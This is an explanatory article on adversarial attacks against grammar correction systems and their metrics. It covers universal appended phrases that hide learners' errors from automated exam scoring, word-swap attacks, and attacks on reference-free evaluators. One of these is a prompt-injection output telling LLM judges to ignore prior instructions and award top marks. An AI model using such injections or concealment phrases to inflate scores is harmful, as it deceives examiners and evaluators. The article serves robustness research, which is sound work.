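# How small changes to learner text can stop grammar correction systems from correcting errors

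## How grammar correction systems work and how their edits become a score

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of correcting the errors in a sentence while keeping its meaning. In *Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) call the name something of a misnomer, since the systems also correct spelling, punctuation and word choice. Writing assistants such as the one in Google Docs use GEC. Test makers can also use it to judge how well somebody writes, since a text that needs few corrections is presumably by a stronger writer.

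Like other neural networks, GEC systems can produce wrong outputs when their input changes slightly. An adversarial attack is a change made deliberately to cause a wrong output. In GEC, an attack can make a system miss errors that it would have corrected in the original text. A harmless rewording elsewhere in the sentence can have the same effect by accident.

### One sentence through three kinds of system

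*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentence "A ten years old boy go school". A correct version is "A ten-year-old boy goes to school."

A sequence-to-sequence system treats correction as translation from faulty English into correct English. An encoder turns the input into numerical vectors, and a decoder writes the whole corrected sentence one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already written. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) write this as Pr(y_k | y_<k, x) in *Beyond Hard Samples*, where y_k is the token at step k. A good system gives "goes" a higher probability than "go" after "boy", and "to" a higher probability than "school" after "goes". Correctors built on T5 and BART, two general-purpose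 text models, work this way. Most words in a learner's text need no correction, so training also teaches the system to copy. Raina, Lu and Gales (2022) describe a strong bias towards predicting tokens that are already in the input in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*.

An edit-tagging system labels each input token instead of writing a new sentence, and a simple program then carries out the labels. GECToR, which Omelianchuk and colleagues built at the writing-software company Grammarly, has about 5,000 labels. One means keep, one means delete, 1,167 each append a particular token, and 3,802 each replace the current token with a particular one. The other 29 make grammatical or typographical changes, such as turning a plural noun into a singular or joining two words with a hyphen. In the training data, the example's "A" and "old" get the keep label, "years" gets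 the label for a singular noun, and "go" gets the label for the third-person verb form.

GECToR can give each token only one label per pass, but "go" needs one label to change it to "goes" and another to add "to" after it. GECToR therefore runs again on its own output. In an example from Omelianchuk and colleagues, the first pass produces "A ten-years old boy goes school", the second produces "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and the third adds the full stop, for a total of six corrections. Because GECToR chooses all the labels in a pass at once, it is up to ten times as fast as a sequence-to-sequence system from 2019.

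A prompted large language model needs no training on correction pairs. The user supplies an instruction and the sentence, and the model generates its answer token by token. The simplest prompt in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tells the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, or to copy the sentence if there are none. That instruction allows an answer such as "A boy of ten attends school", which is good English but changes far more than the errors. Karpo and Chernodub call this overcorrection and found it in all seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. Their stricter prompts demand minimal edits and forbid paraphrase.

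All three designs can easily leave text unchanged. The decoder can copy it, the tagger can label it "keep", and the language model can return it as it was. A concealment attack is a change to a faulty sentence meant to stop the system from correcting errors already in it, so it only has to push the system towards leaving those errors unchanged.

### How ERRANT finds the edits

An edit is one insertion, deletion or replacement that helps turn the input into the corrected output. Sequence-to-sequence systems and language models return only text, so researchers extract the edits with a separate tool. They usually use ERRANT, the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*.

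ERRANT first aligns the two sentences. It uses the Damerau-Levenshtein algorithm, which looks for the cheapest series of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that turns one sequence into the other. The costs take account of part of speech and dictionary form, so that "go" tends to pair up with "goes" and not with some unrelated neighbour. A set of merging rules then decides whether adjacent changes make up one edit or several. Finally, roughly 50 further rules sort each edit into one of 25 main categories, such as spelling or verb tense, and most labels also carry a prefix:

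- M (missing): the output has a token that the input lacks.
- R (replaced): the output has a different token in the same place.
- U (unnecessary): the input has a token that the output drops.

ERRANT's page on the software index PyPI, *ERRANT v3.0.2*, gives the example "This are gramamtical sentence", corrected to "This is a grammatical sentence". ERRANT extracts three edits from this pair: a verb replaced for subject-verb agreement, a missing determiner and a replaced misspelling. If "I like the ice cream" were corrected to "I like ice cream", the edit would be labelled as an unnecessary determiner. The English scheme has about 55 labels when prefixes and subtypes are included, according to *METC* (2026), a paper on a multilingual classifier of error types. Adapting ERRANT to another language requires a new tagger, parser, dictionary and rule set.

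The merging step matters because it can change the number of edits even when the corrected sentence stays the same. If a correction substitutes two adjacent words, deletes the next and inserts another, ERRANT can count this as four edits, three or one, depending on optional settings. Its default rules are designed to imitate human annotators, and Bryant and colleagues found that the resulting edits matched human edits with an F1 of 80–85% on several datasets (the next paragraphs define F1).

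### Precision, recall and why the field prefers precision

To evaluate a system, researchers compare its edits with reference edits, which human annotators made on the same text. An edit that matches a reference edit in both position and correction is a true positive (TP). A system edit with no match is a false positive (FP), and a reference edit that the system failed to make is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

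Precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the system's edits that were right, and recall is the share of the needed edits that it made. The F-score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. GEC researchers normally set β = 0.5, which gives precision twice the weight of recall. Suppose a passage has three reference edits. System A makes only one of them and no other edits, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3. System B makes all three but adds six that are not in the reference, so its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.50, but System A has an F0.5 of 0.71 and System B has 0.38.

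The preference comes from teaching, where a learner who sees a correct phrase marked as wrong may unlearn correct usage. *Context is Key* (2019), a paper on detecting learners' errors, justifies F0.5 on the grounds that such false alarms can harm language learning.

Developers tune their systems for the standard score, F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall. Omelianchuk and colleagues added a constant bonus to the probability of GECToR's "keep" label and set a minimum error probability below which the system leaves a sentence unchanged. On the CoNLL-2014 test set, precision rose from 66.7 to 77.5 and recall fell from 49.9 to 40.2. F0.5 rose from 62.5 to 65.3, while F1, computed from the same figures, would have fallen from about 57 to 53. Systems can therefore score higher by leaving text unchanged when in doubt, which helps an attacker who wants errors to go uncorrected.

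### The test sets

Five collections of English sentences supply most of the results on attacks and rewording. Bryant and colleagues describe the first four in their survey.

FCE consists of answers that intermediate learners wrote in the First Certificate in English exam. Its test portion has about 2,700 sentences, with corrections by a single annotator.

CoNLL-2014 has 1,312 sentences from 50 student essays on two topics, genetic testing and social media. Two annotators made the official corrections, and researchers later collected 16 more sets of corrections.

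BEA-2019 covers the widest range of writers, from beginners to native-speaking undergraduates. Its 4,477 test sentences have five sets of corrections. The organisers keep these corrections private and score systems through an online platform, so some studies use the public development set instead.

JFLEG has only 747 test sentences, each with four crowdsourced corrections meant to read as fluent English. In "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience", a fluent correction would change "explain to you" to "tell you about", a change that a minimal correction would not make.

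TEM-8 comes from a high-level exam in China for students of English. Exam experts designed its errors, so they are not mistakes that learners made. *RobustGEC* (2023) introduced the set and includes 1,185 of its sentences. They average 1.47 errors each, compared with 2.60 for the paper's CoNLL-2014 sentences and 3.12 for its BEA-2019 sentences.

By convention, each of the older benchmarks has its own scorer. Researchers score BEA-2019 with ERRANT and JFLEG with GLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and doesn't need edits. For CoNLL-2014 they use M², which chooses the edit boundaries that give the system the highest score. Robustness studies don't always follow this convention, so their scores can look surprisingly low next to published ones. The RoBERTa version of GECToR scored 64.0 on CoNLL-2014 with M² in its own paper, but 56.8 in a study by Raina and colleagues, who extract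 edits with ERRANT. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a study than across studies.

The systems have also improved since most of the attack studies. GECToR's best single model reached an F0.5 of 72.4 on the BEA-2019 test set in 2020. In 2026, Karpo and Chernodub got 78.32 from Gemini 3.1-Pro with a carefully tuned prompt and 15 sentences per request. That is within 0.4 points of the best single model trained on grammar correction data.

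### Counting edits to grade a candidate

Raina and colleagues define a fluency score that needs no human corrections. A GEC system corrects the candidate's sentence, ERRANT extracts the edits, and the score S(x) is the number of edits. A lower score means better fluency, and zero means perfect fluency.

Under this rule, the examiner counts the system's edits without checking whether they are right. GECToR counts six corrections in "A ten years old boy go school", so its writer gets six penalty points. If the system returned the sentence unchanged, the writer would get none, the same as someone who had written it flawlessly. A candidate can therefore improve the score either by writing better or by making the system miss more errors. False positives penalize honest candidates, so examiners have their own reason to want high precision, but the low recall that comes with it helps weak writers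 even when nobody cheats.

The edit count also depends on how the examiner runs the system. Karpo and Chernodub gave Gemini 3.1-Pro the same BEA-2019 development sentences in different batch sizes. The model left 33.8% of the sentences unchanged when it received one per request, and 50.5% when it received 120. An examiner who counted edits would therefore have scored about one sentence in six as flawed with the smaller batch size but perfect with the larger one.

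Published accounts of large operational tests describe scoring that uses more than a count of edits. ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE, lists the proportion of grammar, usage and mechanics errors among the features of its e-rater scoring engine. The other features cover vocabulary, style, organisation, development and idiomatic phrasing. ETS combines e-rater scores with human ratings for the GRE's analytical writing and the TOEFL iBT's independent and integrated writing tasks. The only available weights are old and second-hand. *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?*, a test-preparation page from TOEFL Resources, gives the 2010 weights as 7% for grammar, 8% for usage, 10% for mechanics and 61% for organisation and development combined. Its writer warns that this information is probably out of date.

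The Duolingo English Test relies more on automation. Duolingo states that automated models generate the scores and that a review follows as part of certification. According to Times Higher Education, the models were trained on thousands of expert-rated samples and assess content, coherence, vocabulary, grammar and fluency.

None of these accounts describes a test that grades people by edit count alone, and Raina and colleagues claim only that GEC systems can form a part of automated assessment. Their scenario also assumes that no human reads the text. In a test like the GRE, a candidate who hid every error from the machine would improve only one component of the machine's score, and a human rater would still grade the writing. Scoring by edit count alone is best understood as a simplified model of assessment, useful because it isolates the part that an attack on a corrector could distort.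 The concern isn't purely academic, since Cambridge Assessment, an exam board, helped to fund the research.

### What an attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can read its parameters and the probability it gives to each token. Tang and colleagues classify an earlier attack by Wang and Zheng (2020) as white-box. It finds the positions where the model is weakest and then puts errors there. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model but can usually send it inputs and study the outputs. An exam candidate can't do even that, because the corrector runs after the exam is over.

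A universal attack avoids this obstacle. It is one fixed change, found in advance, that works on any input, such as a phrase that the candidate appends to every sentence. Raina and colleagues imagine candidates buying such a phrase and memorising it. The seller needs a GEC system to search with, but it could be a freely available one if the phrase also works on the system behind the exam. Universality is therefore separate from access, because a candidate can use the phrase without any of the thousands of queries or full access to some model that finding it may require.

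### Three meanings of "robust"

The word "robustness" covers three different properties in this literature, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

Raina and colleagues consider a system robust if it resists attempts to hide errors from it. The attacker leaves the learner's errors unchanged and adds text around them. The attack succeeds if the system then makes fewer edits than before.

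Tang and colleagues test whether a system can handle added errors. Their attacks replace words where the model is likely to go wrong, using a grammatical mistake, a synonym or an antonym. A robust system corrects the added errors as well as the original ones. Exam candidates have little to gain from such attacks, which make their text worse. The attacks matter more for people whose writing happens to contain a combination of mistakes that the system handles badly. Raina and colleagues considered existing methods of training systems against added errors unsuitable for their own problem, because those methods tailor each attack to a single sentence and don't target hidden errors.

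*RobustGEC* studies whether a system's corrections stay consistent when the context changes. In its opening example, a T5-based system correctly changes "play" to "playing" in "I like play basketball". After a user makes small changes elsewhere in the sentence, the same system leaves "play" alone and rewrites "hockey" as "ice hockey". These context perturbations represent ordinary revisions by users, not attacks. They must not add errors or alter the existing errors and their corrections, so any difference in the system's behaviour is a fault in the system. Because a corrector that returned every sentence unchanged would be perfectly consistent, the benchmark reports precision, recall and F0.5 as well as measures of consistency.

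## How the damage from an attack is measured

Researchers measure the damage from an attack by running a system on the original text and on the altered text, then comparing the results. They can compare how many edits the system makes, how well those edits match human corrections, or simply whether the edits stay the same. Studies of GEC use ten main measures:

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
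|---|---|---|
| Average edits | Edits the system makes, divided by the number of sentences | How many penalty points does a writer get? |
| Zero-edit fraction | Share of sentences in which the system changes nothing | How many sentences pass as perfect? |
| Drop in F0.5 | F0.5 on the original text minus F0.5 on the altered text | How much overall accuracy does the system lose? |
| Correction rate | Correct edits divided by reference edits | How many of the errors does the system fix? |
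| Insertion rate | Edits that match no reference edit, divided by reference edits | How many unwanted edits does it make? |
| Token-level recovery rate (TR) | Share of attacked positions that the system restores | How much of the attack does it undo? |
| Sentence-level recovery rate (SR) | Share of attacked sentences in which it restores every attacked position | How often does it undo the whole attack? |
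| Context Robustness Score (CRS) | Share of cases in which it makes the same corrections in every variant | How often can a user reword freely without changing the corrections? |
| Pairwise score (P-CRS) | Share of reworded variants that get the same corrections as the original | How often does a single rewording leave the corrections alone? |
| Best-to-worst gap | F0.5 on the best variant of each case minus F0.5 on the worst | How far can wording alone move the score? |

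### Counting edits

Average edits is the mean number of edits the system makes per sentence, a count that automated assessment uses as a fluency score. Raina and colleagues search for the attack phrase that gives the lowest average on a set of training sentences, but they judge its success mainly by the zero-edit fraction. An attack that cut every sentence from four edits to two would halve the average but leave the zero-edit fraction at zero, because the system would still edit every sentence.

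The zero-edit fraction is often high before any attack, because some sentences contain no errors and the system misses the errors in others. In the 2022 study by Raina and colleagues, GECToR left 44% of the FCE test sentences unchanged before the attack and 55% after they added a phrase designed to fool it. That is a rise of 11 percentage points, or 25% of the starting value. The number of sentences that GECToR edited fell by about a fifth. Because the same change can be described in all three ways, a reported "increase of 25%" is hard to interpret without the starting value.

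The measured damage depends on which sentences researchers include in the average. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, replaced male words such as "he" with female ones and ran the text through Gramformer, a public sequence-to-sequence system built on T5. In the 40 FCE sentences that contained male words, the system made six fewer edits in total, and the average number of edits per sentence fell from 2.100 to 1.950, or about 7%. Over all 2,734 sentences, the same six edits lowered the average from 1.428 to 1.425, or 0.2%, which is closer to what a candidate would gain over a whole exam.

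A system may also edit the attack phrase itself, and if it deletes the phrase, the candidate gets a penalty point. Raina and colleagues found that this effect was small, with only 4% of Gramformer's edits falling inside the phrase. They remove the phrase from the output before calculating precision and recall, so that deleting it doesn't count as a false positive.

### Why F0.5 understates concealment

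Suppose a text has 100 reference edits. A system makes 80 edits, 40 of them correct. Under a concealment attack, it makes 56 edits, 28 of them correct.

| | Before | Under attack | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 80 | 56 | −30% |
| Precision | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| Recall | 40.0 | 28.0 | −30% |
| F1 | 44.4 | 35.9 | −19% |
| F0.5 | 47.6 | 43.2 | −9% |

The candidate avoids 30% of the penalty points, but F0.5 falls by only 4.4 points because the attack does not change precision, which has more weight than recall in F0.5.

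F0.5 can even rise during a successful attack. If the system in the example made 40 edits under attack and 30 were correct, its precision would be 75% and its recall 30%. F0.5 would rise from 47.6 to 57.7, even though the system made half as many edits and missed ten errors it used to correct.

The real figures are close to those in the table. Adding a four-word attack phrase after each FCE sentence barely changed Gramformer's precision, which fell from 51.6 to 51.3, but cut its recall from 43.7 to 30.7. Raina and colleagues report that F0.5 fell from 49.8 to 45.2. The same precision and recall figures imply that F1 fell from 47.3 to 38.4 and the number of edits fell by about 29%. A reader who saw only the F0.5 scores might conclude that the attack had done little damage.

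Correction and insertion rates help explain a fall in the edit count. In the worked example, both rates fall from 0.40 to 0.28. The system makes 12 fewer correct edits and 12 fewer unwanted ones, so half of the candidate's gain comes from hiding errors and half from avoiding false alarms that an honest marker would have ignored. The overall correction rate is the same as recall. The insertion rate divides unwanted edits by the number of reference edits, so it can exceed 1 and is not one minus precision.

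Raina and colleagues calculate both rates separately for missing, replaced and unnecessary words. The attack phrase distorts these results because most edits inside it are deletions, which ERRANT labels as unnecessary words. They estimate that these deletions add about 0.10 to the insertion rate for that category. Without adjusting for this, the attack would seem to affect unnecessary words less than it does.

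### When an attack adds errors

A concealment attack doesn't change the list of errors, so the scores before and after the attack measure performance on the same task. An error-adding attack makes the list longer, and the scores then depend on how the researchers treat the new errors.

Suppose an attacker changes "goes" to "go" and the system fails to change it back. If the scorer compares the output with the attacked sentence, and the reference edits include a correction for the new error, this failure is a false negative and lowers recall. If the scorer compares the output with the learner's original sentence, "go" looks like a bad edit by the system, so it counts as a false positive and lowers precision.

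Tang and colleagues (2023) report that, for a standard Transformer system on CoNLL-2014, precision fell from 68.9 to 34.1 on average across four kinds of attack, while recall fell only from 43.9 to 39.7. Concealment has the opposite pattern, lowering recall more than precision. F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall, so it fell sharply here, from 61.8 to 34.9. A 27-point drop from added errors and a 5-point drop from an attack phrase therefore don't show that added errors are five times as harmful.

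The size of the drop is also a poor guide to which system is better to use. In *Improving Grammatical Error Correction Models with Purpose-Built Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Zheng (2020) added one error to each CoNLL-2014 sentence at a place where the system under test was unsure. They compared a basic Transformer, a Transformer they had trained repeatedly on attacked sentences, and an earlier model with a mechanism for copying words.

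| System | F0.5 before | Drop | F0.5 after | Added errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Transformer | 49.1 | 12.8 | 36.3 | 18.9% |
| Transformer trained on attacks | 52.0 | 12.1 | 39.9 | 39.5% |
| Copying model | 59.5 | 16.1 | 43.4 | 16.7% |

The copying model had the largest drop and corrected the smallest share of the added errors, but it still had the highest F0.5 after the attack because it started so far ahead. Somebody choosing a corrector for learners would probably prefer it, while somebody studying resistance to this attack would prefer the Transformer trained on attacks. The comparison is imperfect because each system faced errors chosen for its own weak spots, so the three didn't correct the same text. Wang and Zheng's "correction rate", shown in the last column, covers only the added errors, whereas Raina and colleagues use the term for all reference edits.

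### Recovery rates

Tang and colleagues introduced the recovery rate to measure correction only at the attacked positions. They record each position they change, align the system's output with the correct sentence using ERRANT, and check whether the system restored the right word. The rate has two versions, TR and SR. TR counts each restored word, while SR counts a sentence only if the system restores every attacked word in it, so the two are equal when each sentence has one attacked position.

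As the number of attacked positions per sentence rises, SR falls faster than the share of attacked words restored. The BART system in the study restored 38.2% of attacked words with one per sentence, 27.2% with two and 18.1% with three. Its SR was 38.2%, 16.6% and 5.3%. If the system's successes were independent, SR would have been only about 7% with two positions and 0.6% with three. The successes must therefore cluster in certain sentences, presumably the easier ones.

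Recovery rates can also misrepresent the damage. The system has to restore the exact word used in the correct sentence, so a good alternative counts as a failure. Edits elsewhere in the sentence don't count, so a system could restore every attacked word, add errors to the rest of the text and still get a perfect recovery rate.

A June 2026 test shows how far recovery and F0.5 can diverge. In *CoCoGEC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues changed words at one to five positions in TEM-8 sentences and had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight language model, correct them.

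| Attacked positions | F0.5 | TR (%) | SR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.98 | 27.39 | 27.39 |
| 2 | 15.44 | 38.59 | 27.05 |
| 3 | 18.73 | 30.77 | 16.26 |
| 4 | 20.33 | 23.54 | 8.31 |
| 5 | 21.29 | 18.47 | 3.90 |

The model's F0.5 score rose with each additional attack, even though its SR, the share of sentences it fully repaired, fell from more than a quarter to one in 26.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model makes four edits per sentence regardless of the attack, and the added errors are the only ones to find. With one added error and a recovery rate of 27%, an average of about 0.27 edits per sentence are correct, so precision is 7%. With five added errors and a recovery rate of 18%, the average is about 0.92 and precision is 23%. F0.5 would then be about 8 with one error and 22 with five, close to the reported scores. The score rises because there are more errors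 to correct, not because the model has improved.

F0.5 can still compare two systems on the same attacked text, but it can understate the difference between them. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on sentences with altered contexts. With one attacked position, this version restored 37.40% of the attacked words, ten points more than the original model, but its F0.5 was only 1.5 points higher. With five positions, its advantage in TR shrank to 0.7 points.

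### Consistency across rewordings

Each case in *RobustGEC* consists of an original sentence and five harmless rewordings. If a system makes the same corrections in the original and only four of the rewordings, the case adds nothing to CRS and counts as 4/5 in P-CRS. In 2023, BART scored 43.5 overall on CRS and 85.4 on P-CRS.

These two scores reflect nearly the same result, despite the gap between them. If each rewording independently had an 85.4% chance of getting the same corrections as the original, all five would do so in about 45% of cases. CRS is low mainly because it requires all five to match. On the same assumption, the system would score about 21 with ten rewordings per case, so CRS values are comparable only between tests that use the same number of rewordings.

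The best-to-worst gap also depends on the number of variants. *RobustGEC* calculates the gap by scoring the whole set twice, once using the variant with the highest F0.5 in each case and once using the lowest. BART scored 58.95 on its best variants and 34.82 on its worst, a gap of 24.13 points. Adding another variant can widen the gap, by raising the best score or lowering the worst, but can't narrow it.

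Suppose a system has an 80% chance of correcting a certain error in any given variant. With two variants, it would succeed on the better one 96% of the time and on the worse one 64% of the time, a gap of 32 points. With six variants, the gap would be about 74 points, even though the system was no less reliable. The low end of the range fairly describes the result for an unlucky user, or for an attacker who tries every variant and keeps the worst, but it overstates the loss from a typical rewording. Random variation in a language model's answers would also widen the gap, so the study had good reason to turn off random sampling when it tested ChatGPT.

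Neither CRS nor P-CRS measures whether the corrections are right, so a system that never edits anything scores 100 on both. Its F0.5 is already zero before the attack, so it can't drop, and its best-to-worst gap is also zero. A system that always makes the same wrong edit is equally consistent.

Less extreme forms of this problem occur in practice. As a control for a training method, *RobustGEC* includes a version of GECToR with a stronger bias towards its "keep" label and no further training. CRS rose from 46.6 to 51.3, while recall fell from 33.4 to 27.9. F0.5 also rose, from 48.4 to 49.4, so it didn't reveal the drop in recall. A gain in consistency is therefore convincing only if recall doesn't fall, or if the gain is larger than the one from making the system make fewer corrections.

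### Metrics that need no human corrections

Reference edits are expensive and never cover every acceptable correction. Reference-free metrics don't need them, because they use a trained model to score the corrected sentence. In ordinary comparisons, these metrics rank systems much as human judges do, with correlations above 0.9 in most cases on a benchmark of 14 systems. However, *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) showed that bad corrections can easily get high scores from them.

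The target here is the evaluator, not the corrector. The learner's text stays as it is, and the attacker is somebody who builds a correction system and wants an undeserved high score for it. The attack consists of the system's output. Goto and colleagues built one such system for each kind of metric and compared them with ten genuine systems on the BEA-2019 development set:

- SOME combines scores for grammar (with a weight of 0.55), fluency (0.43) and preserved meaning (0.02). Since meaning hardly counts, the attack returns "The weather is mild." for every input. It scored 1.013, against 0.846 for the best genuine system.
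- Scribendi gives a changed sentence one point if a language model finds it more predictable than the input and the two look similar enough. An unchanged sentence gets zero, and any other change loses a point. The attack replaces one word, for example turning "You will be interesting in this job?" into "What will be interesting in this job?" It scored 4,179 out of a possible 4,384, and the best genuine system scored 2,200.
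- IMPARA scores the quality of the output, provided that its meaning seems close enough to that of the input. The attack looks through 3.6 million sentences for a well-written one on a similar subject. For the same question about a job, it returned "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." It scored 0.911, against 0.763.
- LLM judges are language models that rate corrections from 1 to 5. The attack returns an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and give a 5. It came first in five of six tests, which used GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models may resist it better.

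As a partial remedy, Goto and colleagues averaged each system's rank across several metrics, expecting an output designed for one metric to do badly on the others. None of the four attacks ranked first by this average. However, the attack designed for IMPARA also beat every genuine system on SOME, and it finished fifth of 14 when the average covered SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA.

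## Fixed phrases and word swaps that hide errors in any sentence

Exam candidates can't query the corrector, so they need a universal attack that works on any sentence they write. Researchers at Cambridge University have studied two such attacks on grammar correction systems. One adds a fixed phrase after every sentence, and the other replaces words listed in a short dictionary wherever they occur.

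### A method from speaking tests

Two of the three researchers who devised the appended phrase had already tried the idea on a speaking test. *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems* (Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020) used answers from Linguaskill Business, a business English test. A speech recogniser transcribed each answer, and a neural network graded the transcript from 0 to 6 on a scale based on the CEFR, the European scale of language ability. Adding the same six words to the end of each transcript raised the average score of 202 speakers from 3.49 to 4.33, nearly a whole level. Adding twenty words raised it to about 5.7. Random phrases did not raise scores, so the gain came from the choice of words, not the extra length.

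They found the words with a greedy search, which chooses one word at a time. A simpler grader first narrowed the vocabulary to the 100 most promising words. The search tries each of these as the first word of the phrase, measures the average score over a separate set of speakers, and keeps the best, then repeats this for each later word. A six-word phrase takes 600 trials, whereas testing every six-word sequence of the 100 words would take a trillion.

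### Searching for the fewest edits

For their 2022 study of GEC, Raina and colleagues reversed the goal. They looked for the phrase that gives the lowest average number of edits:

δ̂ = argmin over δ of (1/J) × Σ S(x_j ⊕ δ)

Here x_j is one of J learner sentences, δ is a phrase of N words, ⊕ appends the phrase to the sentence, and S counts the system's edits. The best phrase, δ̂, gives the fewest edits on average, so it may make no difference to some sentences and even add edits to others, but a candidate who uses it throughout an exam should receive fewer edits overall.

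The formula contains no reference edits, so an attacker needs a correction system and learner sentences but no human corrections. Raina and colleagues used the training portion of FCE, which has about 31,000 sentences, and ran the search on Gramformer, the sequence-to-sequence system built on T5. They chose Gramformer because it was easier to obtain than GECToR, as it would be for an attacker. However, they had first trained it further on Cambridge's own learner texts, so the system they attacked differed somewhat from the public version. They do not report testing whether a phrase found on the public version would work equally well.

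A greedy search can miss the best phrase, and this one apparently did. When Raina and colleagues accepted only words that kept the text below a detector's threshold for unnatural language, the search found a phrase that hid more errors than the one from the unrestricted search. A complete unrestricted search would do at least as well on the training data as a restricted one, because it would consider all the same phrases and more. An attacker with more time or computing power could probably hide more errors than the published figures show.

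Raina and colleagues consider the practical risk small because candidates are unlikely to have the knowledge needed to develop an attack. But in their own scenario, a seller develops the phrase and the candidates only memorise it.

### What one added word does

The published examples use a phrase of a single word, "ink", which stands after the learner's full stop as a sentence of its own. One learner was writing about song lyrics:

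| | Input | Gramformer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | it was nearly impossible to have them. | it was nearly impossible to get them. |
| With the phrase | it was nearly impossible to have them. ink. | it was nearly impossible to have them. ink. |

The system normally replaces "have" with "get". When the extra word is added, it copies the whole sentence unchanged, including the lower-case "ink", which makes no sense there, and the sentence counts as perfect.

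In another example, a learner describes a letter "which was about that you would like me to inform you". Gramformer normally changes "that" to "what" and adds "about" at the end. When the word "ink" follows the sentence, Gramformer still makes the first change but not the second, so the writer gets one penalty point instead of two.

The third example shows a different kind of gain, because the attack prevented an unnecessary edit. The learner wrote "it is not suitable to wear a jean or something", and Gramformer changed "a jean" to "jeans" with or without the attack. Without the attack, it also replaced "suitable" with "fashionable", which changed the meaning and corrected no error.

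### How many errors four words hide

Adding four words after a full stop raised the zero-edit fraction, the share of sentences the system leaves unchanged, by almost 40% on FCE and by more than 100% on CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019. These are relative increases, so the larger ones partly reflect how few sentences the system left unchanged before the words were added. On FCE, the fraction levels off at about 0.56 as the phrase gets longer, so the system makes no edits to more than half of the sentences.

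Raina and colleagues found the phrase using only FCE sentences, then used it on all three test sets. It evidently affects the system's behaviour in general, not just on FCE texts.

On FCE, the phrase cut recall from 43.7 to 30.7 and left precision almost unchanged. The test portion has 4,469 reference edits in this study, so it is possible to turn these percentages back into approximate numbers of edits:

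| Edits in the learners' own text | Before | Under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a reference edit | 1,950 | 1,370 | −580 |
| Match no reference edit | 1,830 | 1,300 | −530 |
| Total | 3,780 | 2,670 | −1,110 |
| Average per sentence | 1.39 | 0.98 | −0.41 |

Nearly half of the lost edits were not among the human annotator's corrections. Some of those would be acceptable alternatives, since FCE has only one annotator, but others would be mistakes by the system. The attack makes Gramformer less likely to make any edit, whether or not the edit corrects a real error.

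If a candidate wrote 20 sentences of this kind, the penalty would fall from about 28 points to 20. The system's few edits to the phrase would add back less than one point. The reduction is still large for memorising four words, though the candidate has to write them 20 times.

### Which kinds of error it hides

Raina and colleagues checked whether the phrase hides some kinds of error better than others. A phrase that mainly hid missing articles, for example, would most help speakers of languages without articles. Correction rates for the 919 missing, 2,954 replaced and 596 unnecessary words in the FCE reference edits all fell by similar amounts as the phrase got longer. These classes are broad, however. Replaced words include misspellings, wrong verb forms and poor word choice, which the phrase could still affect differently.

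Unwanted edits fall less evenly. Short phrases mainly reduce unwanted insertions and replacements. Unwanted deletions fall later, when the phrase is longer and the other two kinds have stopped falling. Raina and colleagues attribute the delay to the system's edits inside the phrase, since 91% of them are deletions, which count as unwanted.

They estimate that these deletions add 0.10 to the insertion rate. To get this, they multiply the total number of edits by 4% (the share inside the phrase) and 91%, then divide by the 596 unnecessary words in the reference. The result is closer to 0.17 if we use the number of edits implied by their precision and recall for the four-word phrase. If so, the phrase suppresses unwanted deletions in the learner's own text more than their adjusted figures suggest, which supports their conclusion that no class of edit is immune.

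### Why the full stop works best

Raina and colleagues also joined the phrase to the sentence with a comma, a colon or no punctuation. These versions raised the zero-edit fraction by 20% to 50%. A full stop was clearly more effective than these on CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019, where it more than doubled the fraction, but not on FCE, where the rise was 40%.

Their explanation is familiarity. Gramformer's further training used about three million inputs, and the system should cope worst with whatever it saw least often. They counted the punctuation marks in those inputs, leaving out the ones at the end:

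| Mark | Count | Per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1,790,282 | 60 |
| Full stop | 214,064 | 7 |
| Colon | 97,964 | 3 |

The explanation fits the comma and the full stop. Most training inputs were single sentences, so text after a full stop was fairly unusual. The explanation doesn't fit the colon, which was rarer still and should have made the best attack. Raina and colleagues say that in more than half of the inputs with a colon, a list with semicolons followed it, so the system learned one fixed way of using colons.

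The argument still fails, because the attack phrase isn't a list with semicolons and the pattern the system learned shouldn't help with it. Without those inputs, there are perhaps 49,000 colons in other uses, less than a quarter of the number of full stops, so if the familiarity account is right, a colon followed by odd words should be even more confusing.

Another possibility is that the full stop keeps the phrase separate from the learner's sentence, so the system can copy the nonsense unchanged. A comma or a colon joins them into a new, badly formed sentence that the system is more likely to edit. This would also explain the result for the version with no punctuation, which a count of punctuation marks can't explain. Deciding between the two accounts would require training the same system on different proportions of multi-sentence inputs, which Raina and colleagues didn't do.

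The attack depends on how an examiner feeds text to the system. If the software first split the text at full stops and corrected each sentence separately, "ink" would be a separate input and could not affect the sentence before it. The candidate would have to use a comma, a colon or no punctuation instead, which hid fewer errors. Raina and colleagues report no results for text split in this way.

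### Does the phrase work on other systems?

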